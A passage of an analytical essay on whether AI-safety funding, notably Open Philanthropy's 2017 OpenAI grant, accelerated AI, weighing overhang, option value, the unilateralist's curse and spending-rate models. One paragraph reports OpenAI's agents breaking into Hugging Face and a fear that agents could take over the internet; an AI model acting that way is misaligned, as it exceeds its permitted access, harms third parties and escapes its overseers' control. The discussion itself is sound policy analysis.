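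He also pointed out that the share given back must average zero across all kinds of progress, because speeding up everything by one day brings the end one day closer. He thought the share was above zero for software research and investment in machine learning, and well below zero for better or more plentiful chips. By his estimate, a grant to a lab like OpenAI would therefore have given back some of the time.

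There is little historical evidence for a sudden catch-up. *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (Jeffrey Heninger, AI Impacts, 2023) reviews several hundred graphs of technological progress for a case in which an outside event stopped progress, the technology's main input kept improving, and rapid growth followed. The closest match was the land speed record, which stalled in 1939 because of the Second World War. Engineers developed jet engines for aircraft in the meantime, and a jet-powered car broke the record in 1963. The record then rose very quickly for two years but didn't quite reach its old trend.

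Heninger suggested several reasons why such cases are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely, and investors and talented people leave a field that has lost its promise. A pause in AI would also reduce demand for the chips that are supposed to keep improving. A reader of the AI Impacts blog objected that AI may be different because its progress may depend mainly on computing power, which will keep getting cheaper even during a pause. The objection is fair, but AI companies are now among the main buyers of advanced chips, so a pause would probably slow chip progress too.

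Most of this debate is about government bans, and a donor who declines to fund a lab isn't banning anything. Zach Stein-Perlman explained in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023) that restraint leads to a later jump only if somebody suddenly lifts or evades it and progress can largely catch up. Without Open Philanthropy's money, OpenAI might have lost some weeks in 2018, but its rivals would have kept using whatever chips they could afford, so any stock of unused computing power would have been tiny.

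*Against “argument from overhang risk”* (2024) argues that we should generally expect the direct effect of slowing down to outweigh a side effect such as an overhang, unless close study shows otherwise. Yudkowsky and Soares note that Sam Altman used the overhang argument in 2023 to defend moving fast, then rushed to build far more computing hardware. His behaviour doesn't refute the argument, but it weakens the hope that going faster early would use up the spare computing power. An overhang would most likely undo a small part of the delay from slowing down.

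### Who leads and who is prepared

A donor might accept a faster race if it put a more careful company in front. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argued that the risks depend heavily on how people build AI, and that a careful lab can start a "race to the top" in which others copy its good practices. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of some practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies soon become more interested in the practice. One of the common objections to slowing down that Katja Grace collected in AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) is that the friendliest and most careful companies would respond to criticism, so reckless ones would reach advanced AI first.

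Amodei accepts that the strategy has a drawback. He says a careful lab has the most influence when it leads, but "being ahead also accelerates the field". He doesn't estimate either effect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

Carlsmith made up an example that shows how the speed of a race can matter more than who wins it. Two countries race to build superintelligence. If the more careful one wins, the chance of extinction is 50%, and if the other wins, it is 60%. If both go slowly, it is 10%. Having the more careful country win reduces the risk by 10 percentage points, but going slowly reduces it by at least 40. With different numbers the winner could matter more, so someone who defends a donation to a careful lab has to estimate both effects.

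A broader defence, which Bergal shares, is that without the early safety movement, the world might have faced the same danger later but less prepared. Suppose that without the movement, serious safety research would have begun in 2023, after ChatGPT, instead of around 2015. Even if the movement brought dangerous AI forward by three years, the eight-year head start would still have given researchers five more years to prepare.

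However, by AI Impacts' estimates, the whole field spent only about $22 million from 2014 to 2017, roughly what the main funders gave every 15 days in 2025. The early spending probably mattered more than that comparison suggests, because it trained people who now lead the field. But training them didn't require a new lab, so this is a stronger defence of the movement as a whole than of the grants and investments that critics object to.

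### A day in 2017 and a day in 2026

Suppose the OpenAI grant brought every later AI system forward by one day. The cost depends on what makes safety work grow.

The harm from speeding up AI by one day in 2017 depends on what makes safety work grow. If it grows with time, as students graduate and organisations learn to hire, researchers lose the last day before dangerous AI arrives, which is very valuable because the field is at its largest then. If it grows with AI capabilities, because better models give researchers more to study and prompt governments to act, the later stages last as long as they would have. The day is lost from the 2017 stage, when few people were working on the problem.

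Measured by funding, an early day and a late day differ about fiftyfold, since the field spent about $29,000 a day in 2017 and about $1.5 million a day in 2025. Christiano's guess implies a smaller gap. He thought one extra day for policy in 2023 was worth far more than two extra days a few years earlier, and he expected the value of a day to double several more times. If it doubled three times between the 2017 stage and the end, an early day would be worth an eighth of a late one. If half of all safety work also follows the calendar and half follows capabilities, a day of acceleration in 2017 loses the equivalent of about 0.56 of a late day.

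Much of the response to AI risk seems to follow advances in AI capabilities. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that AI might soon automate AI research and outpace people's ability to control it. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and his former colleague John Schulman. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, so that society would have "the option to buy time", but they didn't ask for an immediate slowdown.

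Amodei went further that September and called on the industry to slow down. He gave two reasons: AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet. If slowing down bought even an extra year or two before models became that dangerous, he wrote, researchers could greatly reduce the risk. Altman and Musk both responded favourably, according to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

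Karpf also pointed out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors at the time. A leading company has less to fear from a slowdown that applies to everyone, so Amodei's call is weaker evidence than the same call from a company that was behind. The delays Anthropic has imposed on itself are more informative. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, reported that the company has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Amodei wants a law that would make all frontier labs wait 60 to 90 days.

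Anthropic is thus willing to wait alone for roughly a fifth of the time it wants everyone to wait. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, so investors evidently didn't expect the delays to cost it much. Still, people who know the technology well now think weeks matter, and some of them thought in 2023 that a pause of months would be pointless. That fits the view that losing time early did little harm. But training researchers and passing laws take years, so earlier acceleration may have used up some of the time that people at the labs now want.

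### Weighing speed against safety

In July 2023, in the discussion under Remmelt's question, Nick Laing and Ryan Greenblatt tried to weigh the OpenAI grant's benefits against its harms. Greenblatt thought it was quite likely the best grant Open Philanthropy had ever made, because the board seat had made OpenAI easier to influence. Laing objected that if the grant had sped up the AI race by even 0.001%, it could still be very harmful on balance.

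Greenblatt imagined that the grant had made the race 0.001% faster but OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment, and called that an amazingly good trade. He warned that the answer depended on the exact numbers, and that the real speed-up was probably far more than 0.001%. Laing liked the argument. His instinct was that a 0.1% speed-up would do more harm than a 5% increase in focus would do good, but he was so unsure that a decent counterargument could have changed his mind.

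Over ten years, 0.001% is about 53 minutes and 0.1% is about 3.7 days. A speedup of 53 minutes seems very unlikely to outweigh a lasting change at a leading lab. It is much less clear whether 3.7 days would, and that figure is within the plausible range for the grant. Greenblatt and Laing could both be right if the break-even point lies between these two figures.

A grant is worth making if

risk reduction it buys > days lost × risk added per day

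The only quantity anyone has estimated for the OpenAI grant is the number of days lost, with estimates from about one to fifty. The closest thing to an estimate of the risk added per day is Carlsmith's threshold for when deliberate delay is worthwhile. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at 0.1%. If safe superintelligence would end both dangers, a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from AI by more than a threshold somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. Carlsmith thinks this would be quite easy to achieve for at least the first few years. In his hypothetical race, going slowly cuts the risk by 40 points, or 10 points a year if it takes four years.

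Nobody seems to have estimated how much risk the grant removed. One could guess that the total risk is 10%, that a fifth of it depends on OpenAI, and that a 5% greater focus on alignment cuts OpenAI's share by 1%. The grant would then have reduced the total risk by 0.02 percentage points. The table shows the harm to compare with that reduction.

| Time lost | Harm if a year is worth 0.1 points | If a year is worth 1 point | If a year is worth 10 points |
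|---|---|---|---|
| 53 minutes | 0.00001 points | 0.0001 points | 0.001 points |
| 3.7 days | 0.001 points | 0.01 points | 0.1 points |
| 50 days | 0.014 points | 0.14 points | 1.4 points |

With a speed-up of 53 minutes, the grant is worth making in every column. At 3.7 days, it is worth making if a year is worth 1 point, but does five times more harm than good if a year is worth 10. At 50 days, it is worth making only if a year is worth 0.1 points. The guess about OpenAI's focus matters just as much. If the extra focus cut OpenAI's part of the risk by a thousandth, or lasted only a few years, the grant might not be worth making even at 3.7 days.

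Whether the grant passes can also depend on when the days are lost. If a year near the end is worth 1 point, and a day at the 2017 stage is worth an eighth as much as a day near the end, the harm from losing 50 days at the 2017 stage falls from 0.14 points to about 0.017, and the grant narrowly passes.

The same discount wouldn't be enough to justify a much larger speed-up. If safety-minded staff brought AI forward by six months, as in Greenblatt's lowest estimate, the harm after dividing by eight would still be about 0.06 points, which is three times the guessed benefit of the grant. Defenders would have to show that the staff themselves made AI a good deal safer, and Greenblatt thought they probably had.

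## When the risk of backfire is a reason to wait

After years of argument, people still disagree about whether the OpenAI grant made a catastrophe more or less likely. A funder in 2017 had far less evidence. Premise 3 of the argument for restraint is that funders couldn't reliably tell in advance which grants would backfire. Premise 4 is that the benefit of what they would have learned by waiting outweighed the harm from delaying.

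### Why doubt alone doesn't favour doing nothing

A grant for safety research can backfire in many ways. The findings may help someone build a stronger model, or the work may occupy good researchers for years and lead nowhere. Even successful work may prevent a minor accident that would have frightened governments into acting. A grant can also have the opposite of most of these effects, so a funder who thinks about them for long enough may no longer know whether it does more good than harm. Keeping the money can then feel like the safe choice.

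But refusing a grant also has effects, and the funder doesn't know whether those will be good or bad either. A young researcher who can't get a grant may take a capabilities job at a lab instead. If Open Philanthropy had turned OpenAI away, OpenAI might have slowed down for lack of cash, or, as Moskovitz supposed, it might have sold shares sooner and grown faster.

When both choices are uncertain, the funder has to act on its best guess. Suppose it thinks a grant has a 55% chance of removing one unit of risk and a 45% chance of adding one. The chance of backfire makes the expected benefit small, but the grant still removes 0.1 units of risk on average, and refusing it gives that up.

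Some funders may believe that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, and so reject a grant that looks only slightly good on average. That view is defensible, but it would count against the same grant next year too, so it is a reason to refuse the grant rather than delay it.

### Decisions that nobody can undo

The best argument for waiting comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, found that it can be better to put off developing wild land, even when waiting has drawbacks, if people don't know what the land is worth, can't restore it once they have built on it, and will learn more with time. Claude Henry reached the same conclusion that year.

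OECD's *Quasi-option value* illustrates this with a forest that its owner can keep or clear for farming. An owner who waits will find out whether the forest holds valuable genetic information. Keeping it is worth 320 if it does and only 60 if it doesn't. Clearing it after the wait is worth 140 either way, so the owner will keep the forest only if it holds the information. An owner who clears the forest at once gives up this choice.

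Fisher (1997) pointed out in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that the argument doesn't depend on a dislike of risk. Even someone who cares only about the average result should wait if they will learn enough, but without learning they gain nothing by waiting. In *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, Rauchs and Willinger (1996) tested the idea on people making investment choices and found that those who expected more information kept their options more open.

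Economists have disagreed about whether the rule still holds when the decision is how much to invest, which is what a funder usually has to decide. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher concluded in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (2002) that it does in most cases.

A safety funder can stop paying a lab, but it can't take back the models the lab has built or make the investors who followed withdraw. Still, reversibility is a matter of degree, as MichaelA observed in *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* (2023). If others would have caused the same change a little later, the effect of causing it first shrinks with time.

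Delay can be irreversible too. Viscusi (1985), in *Environmental policy choice with an uncertain chance of irreversibility*, found that people should invest less at first if they can't scale back later, but more if they can't scale up later. The OECD chapter gives climate policy as an example of both problems, since money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered, and warming that happens during a delay can't be prevented later.

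AI safety resembles climate policy in this respect. A funder who puts off training researchers can't buy them several years of experience later. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* gives the example of building up AI safety research in China, which will probably take a long time however much money arrives at the end. Open Philanthropy similarly argued that, in charity generally, people who get help today can go on to help others, so the benefits of early giving grow over time.

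Effective altruists knew the argument for delay when Open Philanthropy made its grant to OpenAI. *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* came out in March 2017, the month the grant was announced. It advised the movement to be slow to grow large or take political sides, because the movement might not be able to undo either change. It also warned that keeping options open is useless without a way to learn more about their value.

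### One grant, now or in a year

Suppose a grant has a 70% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 30% chance of doing 20 units of harm. Its expected value is

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = +1

A funder who must decide today should make the grant. Suppose instead the funder can wait a year, and a grant made then would have 80% of the effect, good or bad. If the funder learns during that year which kind of grant it is, it will pay only for the good kind. Waiting is then worth 0.7 × 8 = 5.6, which is 4.6 more than giving now. If the funder learns nothing, the odds stay the same while the possible benefit and harm both shrink, so waiting is worth only 0.8.

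Real information usually falls somewhere in between. Suppose that after a year the funder gets a report that is right with probability q, whether the grant is good or bad, and gives only if the report is favourable. The value of waiting is

0.8 × [0.7 × q × 10 − 0.3 × (1 − q) × 20] = 0.8 × (13q − 6)

This is greater than 1 once q exceeds about 0.56.

| Chance that the report is right | Value of waiting a year | Better choice |
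|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8 (the funder ignores the report and gives anyway) | Give now |
| 60% | 1.4 | Wait |
| 75% | 3.0 | Wait |
| 100% | 5.6 | Wait |

A report only slightly more accurate than a coin toss is therefore enough to justify a year's delay. The possible harm is so large that the funder gains a lot by avoiding even a few bad cases.

The longer the delay, the more accurate the information must be to justify it. If the grant loses a fifth of its remaining value every year, only 33% is left after five years, and the report must be right about 70% of the time to make waiting worthwhile. If the delay is nine years, waiting isn't worthwhile even if the report is certain to be right.

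When a delay would reveal everything, a funder who waits avoids all of the expected harm, here 6 units, but loses a fifth of the expected good, here 1.4 units. With a 20% loss, waiting can therefore only make sense if the expected harm is more than a fifth of the expected good.

### Why the rest of the budget shouldn't wait

Suppose the funder finds a second grant, worth +2 with no risk of harm. If the funder waited a year, this grant would be worth 1.6, and the funder would have learned nothing useful about it. The funder should make this grant at once and hold back only the money for the risky one.

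This assumes that the funder can afford both grants. If it had money for only one, it should wait a year, then make the risky grant if that had proved good and the safe one if not. The expected value would be 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 1.6 = 6.1, about three times what the safe grant is worth today. So a small donor who expects to learn a lot can have good reason to leave its whole budget unspent.

Open Philanthropy could have paid for every fairly safe AI grant it found and still had plenty left for riskier ones. Karnofsky (2016), in *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, wrote that the organization had budgeted 5% of its available capital for the year and was spending well below that. Its staff may not have had time to find and check more grants, but that reason for spending slowly is separate from the risk of backfire.

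Most real grants carry some risk, but the second grant doesn't have to be perfectly safe to be worth funding at once. In the career data on MATS alumni, eight worked in safety for each one in capabilities. If each capabilities hire cancelled out one safety hire, the harm would be an eighth of the good, which is less than the fifth that would be lost by waiting a year. A funder should then pay for the programme immediately, even if waiting would show it exactly which trainees to turn away. If each capabilities hire cancelled out two safety hires, the harm would be a quarter of the good, and waiting a year for that information would be just worthwhile, but no funder could expect to learn that much about people it hadn't trained.

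Premise 3 is therefore too weak to support low spending on every kind of grant. Even in 2017, a funder could see that paying a frontier lab's general expenses would help it build stronger systems, and could treat such grants as riskier than the rest.

Other grants were harder to sort. Research on learning from human feedback, for example, looked like ordinary safety work at the time. Premise 3 is right about such cases. They justify some caution about research that companies could use, but they have very little bearing on whether to fund, say, a group that drafts rules for reporting AI accidents.

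### When several funders judge alone

When several funders consider the same grant and any of them can pay for it alone, it goes ahead if the most optimistic funder likes it, even if all the others think it harmful. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this problem the unilateralist's curse. One of its examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a few rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same and hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland.

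Suppose that a grant's true value is −1 and that each funder's estimate contains a random error with a standard deviation of 1. A single funder then has a 16% chance of mistaking the grant for a good one. The chance that at least one of N funders makes this mistake is 1 − 0.84ᴺ, or 58% for five funders, even if all of them are well-intentioned and unbiased.

The reverse can happen when any one person can block a grant. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. The table applies their model to three ways of deciding.

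| | One funder decides | Any of five funders can act | Three people must all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a grant worth −1 goes ahead | 16% | 58% | 0.4% |
| Chance that a grant worth +1 goes ahead | 84% | Over 99.9% | 60% |

AI safety has mostly resembled the first column. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) assumed that Open Philanthropy had supplied two-thirds of all spending. Other funders partly depended on it too. *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now* (Linch and calebp, 2023) reported that the Long-Term Future Fund had raised about $1.1 million, which Open Philanthropy's matching brought to about $3.3 million. A commenter under *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* wrote that most people in the field were funded directly or indirectly by Open Philanthropy, and that it seemed to lack the capacity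 to evaluate grants.

In such a field, the curse gives the main funder little reason for extra caution. If Open Philanthropy mistakenly turned down a large grant for safety research, usually nobody else could pay for it. If several people inside the foundation also had to approve each grant, its results would have moved towards those in the third column, where harmful grants are very rare but four in ten good ones are rejected.

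The curse fits investments in labs much better. When Anthropic's founders looked for money in 2021 and 2022, they could approach Tallinn, Moskovitz, FTX and others, and didn't need all of them to agree. A safety-minded investor who suspected that a new lab would do harm should have given extra weight to the doubts of those who stayed out. But profit-seeking investors were also in the market, so the company might have gone ahead even if all the worried donors had agreed not to fund it.

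Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. Funders can share what they know, take a vote, or each demand a higher estimated value before acting. In one version of their model, a lone agent should act on any estimate above 0, but each agent in a group of four should act only on an estimate above 1. American microbiologists went further in 1974, when they paused research that combined DNA from different sources until they could agree on safety guidelines. The pause held until they met the following year.

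*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* admits that its lesson is hard to square with history, because mavericks have often been right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most colleagues with the same access probably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds its reply on this admission. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues more narrowly that people are wrong to think the curse afflicts even agents who allow for their own fallibility. AI safety is another case in the mavericks' favour, since it would probably have received nothing if rich donors had voted on it in 2014.

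### A model of when to spend

Cook and Corlouer tried to calculate how fast donors should spend. Their model treats all donors as a single funder that wants to maximise the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) turns out well. Each year, the funder divides its money between research, influence over AI developers, and savings. Research and influence together make up "preparedness". As preparedness increases, the chance of success rises slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again.

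The model has around 40 inputs. The most important are when AGI arrives, how hard it is to make safe, how quickly savings grow and how sharply returns to spending diminish. Cook chose the default values and said that some got as little as five minutes of thought.

| Input | Default value |
|---|---|
| Money for AI safety | $4 billion |
| Growth of savings | 20% a year, falling to 8.5% |
| Effect of doubling a year's research spending | 23% more research that year |
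| Effect of doubling a year's influence spending | 15% more influence that year |
| Loss of old research | About 3% a year |
| Loss of old influence | Half in 2.8 years |

The third row implies that a funder who waits loses a lot of research and can't simply make it up by spending more at the end. If doubling a year's spending yields only 23% more research, $100 million spread evenly over ten years buys about five times as much research as $100 million spent in one year, ignoring interest and the loss of old results.

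For most combinations of inputs, the best spending rate for the 2020s was between 5% and 35% of capital a year. It was highest when safety was hard and AGI was likely by about 2030, and lowest when safety was hard but AGI was likely to take until about 2050. A middle case gave about 12%. When Cook later let nearly all the inputs vary at random, the best fixed rate fell to 4–6% a year. The two researchers estimated that donors were spending at most 3%.

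Other calculations support lower figures. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes a simpler model in which the best rate never exceeds 5% a year, even if AGI is coming soon, though its author says the model isn't correct. A reader of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* on the Effective Altruism Forum doubted a companion model by Cook and Corlouer because it put the heaviest spending after the year when AGI was most likely to arrive.

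Cook and Corlouer's estimate of the donors' wealth, published in October 2022, was also soon out of date. They counted $32.3 billion among effective altruist donors, including $17 billion that belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX collapsed that November. If 15% of the remaining money was for AI safety, as they assumed, that left about $2.3 billion. Spending 5% of it a year would have meant about $115 million, still more than the roughly $80 million that the main funders gave in 2023.

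The model doesn't allow for backfire, since spending can't change when AGI arrives, and research and influence can only help. Cook and Corlouer recognised that safety spending might draw attention to AI and speed up investment in capabilities, but they expected leaving this out to make little difference. They give investing in AI labs as an example of how a funder might buy influence. If a donor put $100 million into a lab, the model would therefore count the influence gained but subtract nothing for the stronger systems the lab built with the money.

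The model can help estimate how much good is lost by delay when grants do no harm. It can't settle whether the risk of harm justified delay, but it helps show what would. If backfire always cancelled 30% of the good that grants do, early and late grants would lose the same share of their value, and the best spending schedule would stay roughly the same. But if backfire cancelled half the good done by early grants and only a fifth of the good done by later ones, because funders had learned to choose better, a later dollar would keep 1.6 times as much of its value as an early one. That could outweigh a moderate loss from waiting.

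Cook guessed that about 86% of the research donors bought in 2017 was still useful in 2022, but that only about 29% of the influence they bought remained. Board seats and personal ties lose their value when a company finds new backers or a rival overtakes it, as happened to Open Philanthropy at OpenAI. A funder who accepted these guesses would have had reason to favour early research over early influence, even if it saw no danger in funding labs.

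### What funders could have learned by waiting

A donor who gave nothing between 2017 and 2022 would still have learned a lot from the news. OpenAI's decision to seek investors, the founding of Anthropic and the release of ChatGPT each gave donors more reason to think that funding a frontier lab would speed up AI.

None of this showed whether the OpenAI grant had done more good than harm. Even Karnofsky, who had sat on OpenAI's board, was still unsure in January 2023. A donor outside OpenAI would have struggled to reach the 70% accuracy that justifies a five-year wait in the worked example.

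The grant would also have lost much more than a fifth of its value with each year of waiting, because the opportunity didn't last. In 2017 a gift of $10 million a year could buy a seat on OpenAI's board. After 2019 OpenAI had investors and no longer needed such gifts. In the worked example, waiting for perfect information is better only if the funder keeps at least a seventh of the grant's value. A donor who offered OpenAI $30 million in 2022 would probably have got less than that. In 2017 Open Philanthropy was effectively choosing between making this grant and never making it, so the option value of waiting could hardly have affected the decision.

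Information is also useless to a donor who doesn't act on it. By 2021 donors had four years of evidence about how OpenAI had changed, and some of them still invested in Anthropic. They may have had good reasons, but their decision makes it hard to argue that five more years of saving would have made donors wiser about labs.

### What they could only learn by funding

Some questions can be answered only by funding the work, such as how many trainees go into capabilities jobs, how well a group of young researchers performs, and whether a safety-minded director can influence a lab. Karnofsky wrote in December 2016 that giving substantially was "the fastest practical way" to build the staff and understanding that Open Philanthropy needed. He also wanted to avoid large, irrevocable decisions that his team couldn't yet support with careful analysis.

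Small grants can satisfy both aims. MichaelA recommends trying a reduced version of a risky action to learn whether the full version would be good. Suppose that in the worked example the funder can only learn whether the grant does good or harm by funding it, and that a tenth of the grant has a tenth of the effect. The small grant is worth 0.1 on average. A year later the funder pays the other nine-tenths only if the first part did good, which adds 0.7 × 0.9 × 8 = 5.04. The total is about 5.1, compared with 1 for making the whole grant at once and 0.8 for waiting without giving anything.

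Open Philanthropy's first grant to what became MATS worked much like this. The first cohort was too small to do much harm even if all its fellows had gone into capabilities work, and it gave later funders results to judge.

Grants to labs are harder to test in this way, because a lab has little reason to offer a board seat for a small grant, and it may do the most harm only after it has grown large. But Open Philanthropy could have committed $10 million to OpenAI for one year instead of $30 million over three. By the second payment, it would have known that Musk had stopped giving, which made its own money far more important to OpenAI's speed and gave it far more bargaining power. By the third, it would have seen OpenAI turn to investors, and could have asked for stronger safety commitments or spent the last $10 million elsewhere. OpenAI might have refused a board seat to a donor who promised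 only one year of funding, though it was short of money and had few other donors.

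## Whether fear of backfire explains the slow spending

Open Philanthropy committed roughly $50 million to technical AI safety research in 2024. In March 2025 its chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote that this spending was too slow. He mainly blamed trouble hiring qualified senior staff and disappointment with the results of earlier technical grants. He did not say that anyone had held money back for fear of speeding up AI.

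Berger's account counts against premise 5 of the argument for restraint, that fear of backfire kept spending low. But he was explaining one programme at one foundation. Other funders, and Open Philanthropy itself in earlier years, may have had different motives.

### What Open Philanthropy's staff blamed

Open Philanthropy was severely short of staff for technical safety grants. Ajeya Cotra began making these grants in November 2022 and later wrote that nobody else there worked mainly on them. In 2024 Open Philanthropy looked for an experienced outsider to run this work but failed to find one, so Peter Favaloro took it over late that year. It was able to hire for other roles. Berger reported that the whole organisation grew from just over 100 people to nearly 150 that year.

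Favaloro wrote in an online discussion that technical grantmaking had depended too much on a few grantmakers, partly because it was hard to hire more. He added that when his colleagues looked for projects they might be missing, they found surprisingly few that were excellent and ready to fund. Another employee said a lack of staff was the main reason for low AI spending and asked readers to encourage people to apply.

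That employee was answering a critic who thought Open Philanthropy spent at most $150 million a year on AI risk, less than 1% of the $20 billion or more it could eventually give. Someone else pointed out that a funder with few staff could give away more money per hour of staff time. The obvious way to do that is to make larger grants. The $30 million grant to OpenAI was 120 times the size of the first grant to what became MATS. Few safety organisations could have used that much money, but a frontier lab easily could, so a shortage of staff may have pushed money towards the riskiest recipients.

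The same explanation goes back to the start of the programme. In 2016 Karnofsky wrote that senior staff time was scarcer than money, that he saw few "shovel-ready" grants in AI, and that it could be a long time before Open Philanthropy recommended large amounts. In 2020 Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* attributed the large swings in its yearly governance spending to staff time and, above all, to which opportunities turned up. (AI governance means the laws, policies and institutions that affect how people develop and use AI.) Staff gave these reasons years before critics accused them of spending too little, so they probably didn't invent the reasons as an excuse.

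Disappointment with earlier grants is also different from fear of backfire, because a project that achieves nothing wastes money but doesn't bring a catastrophe closer. Berger thought Open Philanthropy had been slow to notice that more capable models were making technical safety research more productive.

Opponents of AI safety laws became much better organised in 2024, and Berger wondered whether safety advocates had provoked them by overstepping. But he suggested that such a backfire might explain policy setbacks, not low spending.

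### Telling a shortage from fear

A funder may want to spend more but lack the staff or good applicants to do so, or it may refuse some projects it could pay for because they might do harm. Either way, it ends the year with money left over, so its total spending alone is not enough to identify the motive.

Suppose a foundation has two grantmakers, each of whom can check 20 projects a year, and the average grant is $500,000. It can spend at most $20 million a year. If good projects are plentiful, hiring two more grantmakers raises the limit to $40 million. Suppose instead that only 40 projects exist and the grantmakers reject half of them as too dangerous. The foundation then spends $10 million, and hiring more people won't change that unless the new staff judge the danger differently.

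Open Philanthropy's spending rose soon after it hired. Favaloro's new team published *A Call for AI Safety Research* in early 2025 and expected to spend roughly $40 million on it in five months. That is $8 million a month, about twice the 2024 rate for all technical research. The dangers hadn't receded, since OpenAI and Anthropic had just said that their models were close to being able to help someone design a biological weapon. More staff and a better opinion of the research explain the increase more easily than less fear of backfire does.

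Asya Bergal argued that spillover matters less now that the AI industry is so large, so a defender could reply that fear had faded too. That may have made grantmakers more relaxed, but Berger didn't mention it when he explained why he wanted to spend more.

Open Philanthropy's choice of grants also suggests that fear of speeding up AI was not the main reason for its slow spending. One analyst of its grants database found that tests of AI models accounted for 68% of its technical safety grants in 2024, while its other technical grants had fallen by about 80% since 2022. An Open Philanthropy employee replied that the 2024 data were incomplete, but agreed that much of the money had gone to tests. Developers can also train models on such tests, so a funder worried mainly about speeding up AI probably would not have made them its largest category of technical grants.

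In a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra described how Open Philanthropy thought about saving. In principle, it should make every grant that does more good per dollar than the last dollar it will ever spend. To value that last dollar, she imagined a huge programme to speed up the response to new diseases, and estimated that it would cost about $200 trillion per "world saved". By that measure, a $10 million AI grant was worth making if it cut the chance of an existential catastrophe by more than 1 in 20 million.

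Almost any grant that does some good on average would meet such a low standard. If money went unspent, either Open Philanthropy couldn't find suitable grants or it suspected that the available ones would do harm. Cotra gave the first explanation, saying that the fields were small and that Open Philanthropy was finding substantially fewer opportunities than it wanted. The interviewer suggested that a funder might run out of good options to the point where further spending did harm, but Cotra thought this very unlikely.

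Some of the slow spending was deliberate. Cotra expected the best opportunities to come five or ten years before transformative AI, when the problem would be clearer and more people would want to work on it. Open Philanthropy later raised the standard for its grants on catastrophic risks, and in 2024 it chose to keep the higher standard while aiming to roughly double its spending on those risks. A funder could save for both reasons without believing that its grants are dangerous.

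Funders' public explanations may still be incomplete. A funder can more easily admit to a lack of staff than tell an applicant that their work might endanger the world. An Open Philanthropy employee once warned that people can't infer the reason for a refusal from the refusal alone. In 2025 the head of an advocacy group complained that the five largest AI safety funders judged most governance applications informally, without written criteria. He depended on such funders and had an interest in the matter, but if he is right, outsiders can't check how often fear of harm decided an application.

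Grantmakers also had other worries. A Long-Term Future Fund grantmaker said that legal or public relations concerns had blocked a few grants they liked. Another commenter claimed that Open Philanthropy refused groups associated with certain ideas or causes, however cost-effective their other work was. Protecting its reputation this way makes a foundation spend less without making it more careful about speeding up AI.

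### Where fear did hold money back

The clearest case involves a private donor. When the Long-Term Future Fund was short of money in 2023, one reader wrote that they would send it $300,000–400,000 that day if they weren't worried that AI safety was really a front for funding capabilities, and they did not donate. Open Philanthropy was adding two dollars for each dollar that others gave, so if that matching offer was still open, the fund lost as much as $0.9–1.2 million, enough for 36 to 48 grants at its median AI safety grant of $25,000.

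A grantmaker at the fund, speaking only for themselves, replied that they couldn't promise donations would do more good than harm "because such a claim wouldn't be true". They doubted that anyone trying to improve the long-term future could be more than about 60% or 70% sure of having a good effect. They wrote that the most obvious way to fail was to advance capabilities more than safety. They also admitted that the fund hadn't kept good track of grants that had done harm.

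The grantmaker kept making grants anyway, and compared this to tossing many coins, each slightly biased towards a good result. If each grant has a 60% chance of doing one unit of good and a 40% chance of doing one unit of harm, and the results are independent, 100 grants have about a 97% chance of doing good overall. But grants that rest on the same beliefs about AI tend to succeed or fail together. With a correlation of 0.3 between any two grants, the chance falls to about 64%, hardly better than the 60% for a single grant.

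One of the fund's managers gave a reason to think that withholding money to avoid advancing capabilities could end up advancing them. The manager knew people who were interviewing for capabilities jobs at Anthropic because they wanted something close to safety work with a little job security, and not much else was available. The manager guessed that the fund's lack of money was sending more researchers to Anthropic.

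This donor withheld at most 0.5% of what the main funders gave in 2023. Other donors may have stayed away for the same reason without announcing it. Fear of harm also stopped some spending by organisations, as when Lightcone Infrastructure closed one of its main programmes.

The best evidence of restraint at Open Philanthropy comes from its 2020 account of governance grants. It wrote that it often couldn't tell whether a policy goal would help or harm in the long run. For example, tighter rules in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe or shift AI development to countries with lower safety standards. Faster AI development might make politics less hostile by making people richer, or leave too little time to prepare. Such doubts were often enough for it to give a goal low priority.

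Its example compares two grants of $1 million:

| | Possible results | Average benefit | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
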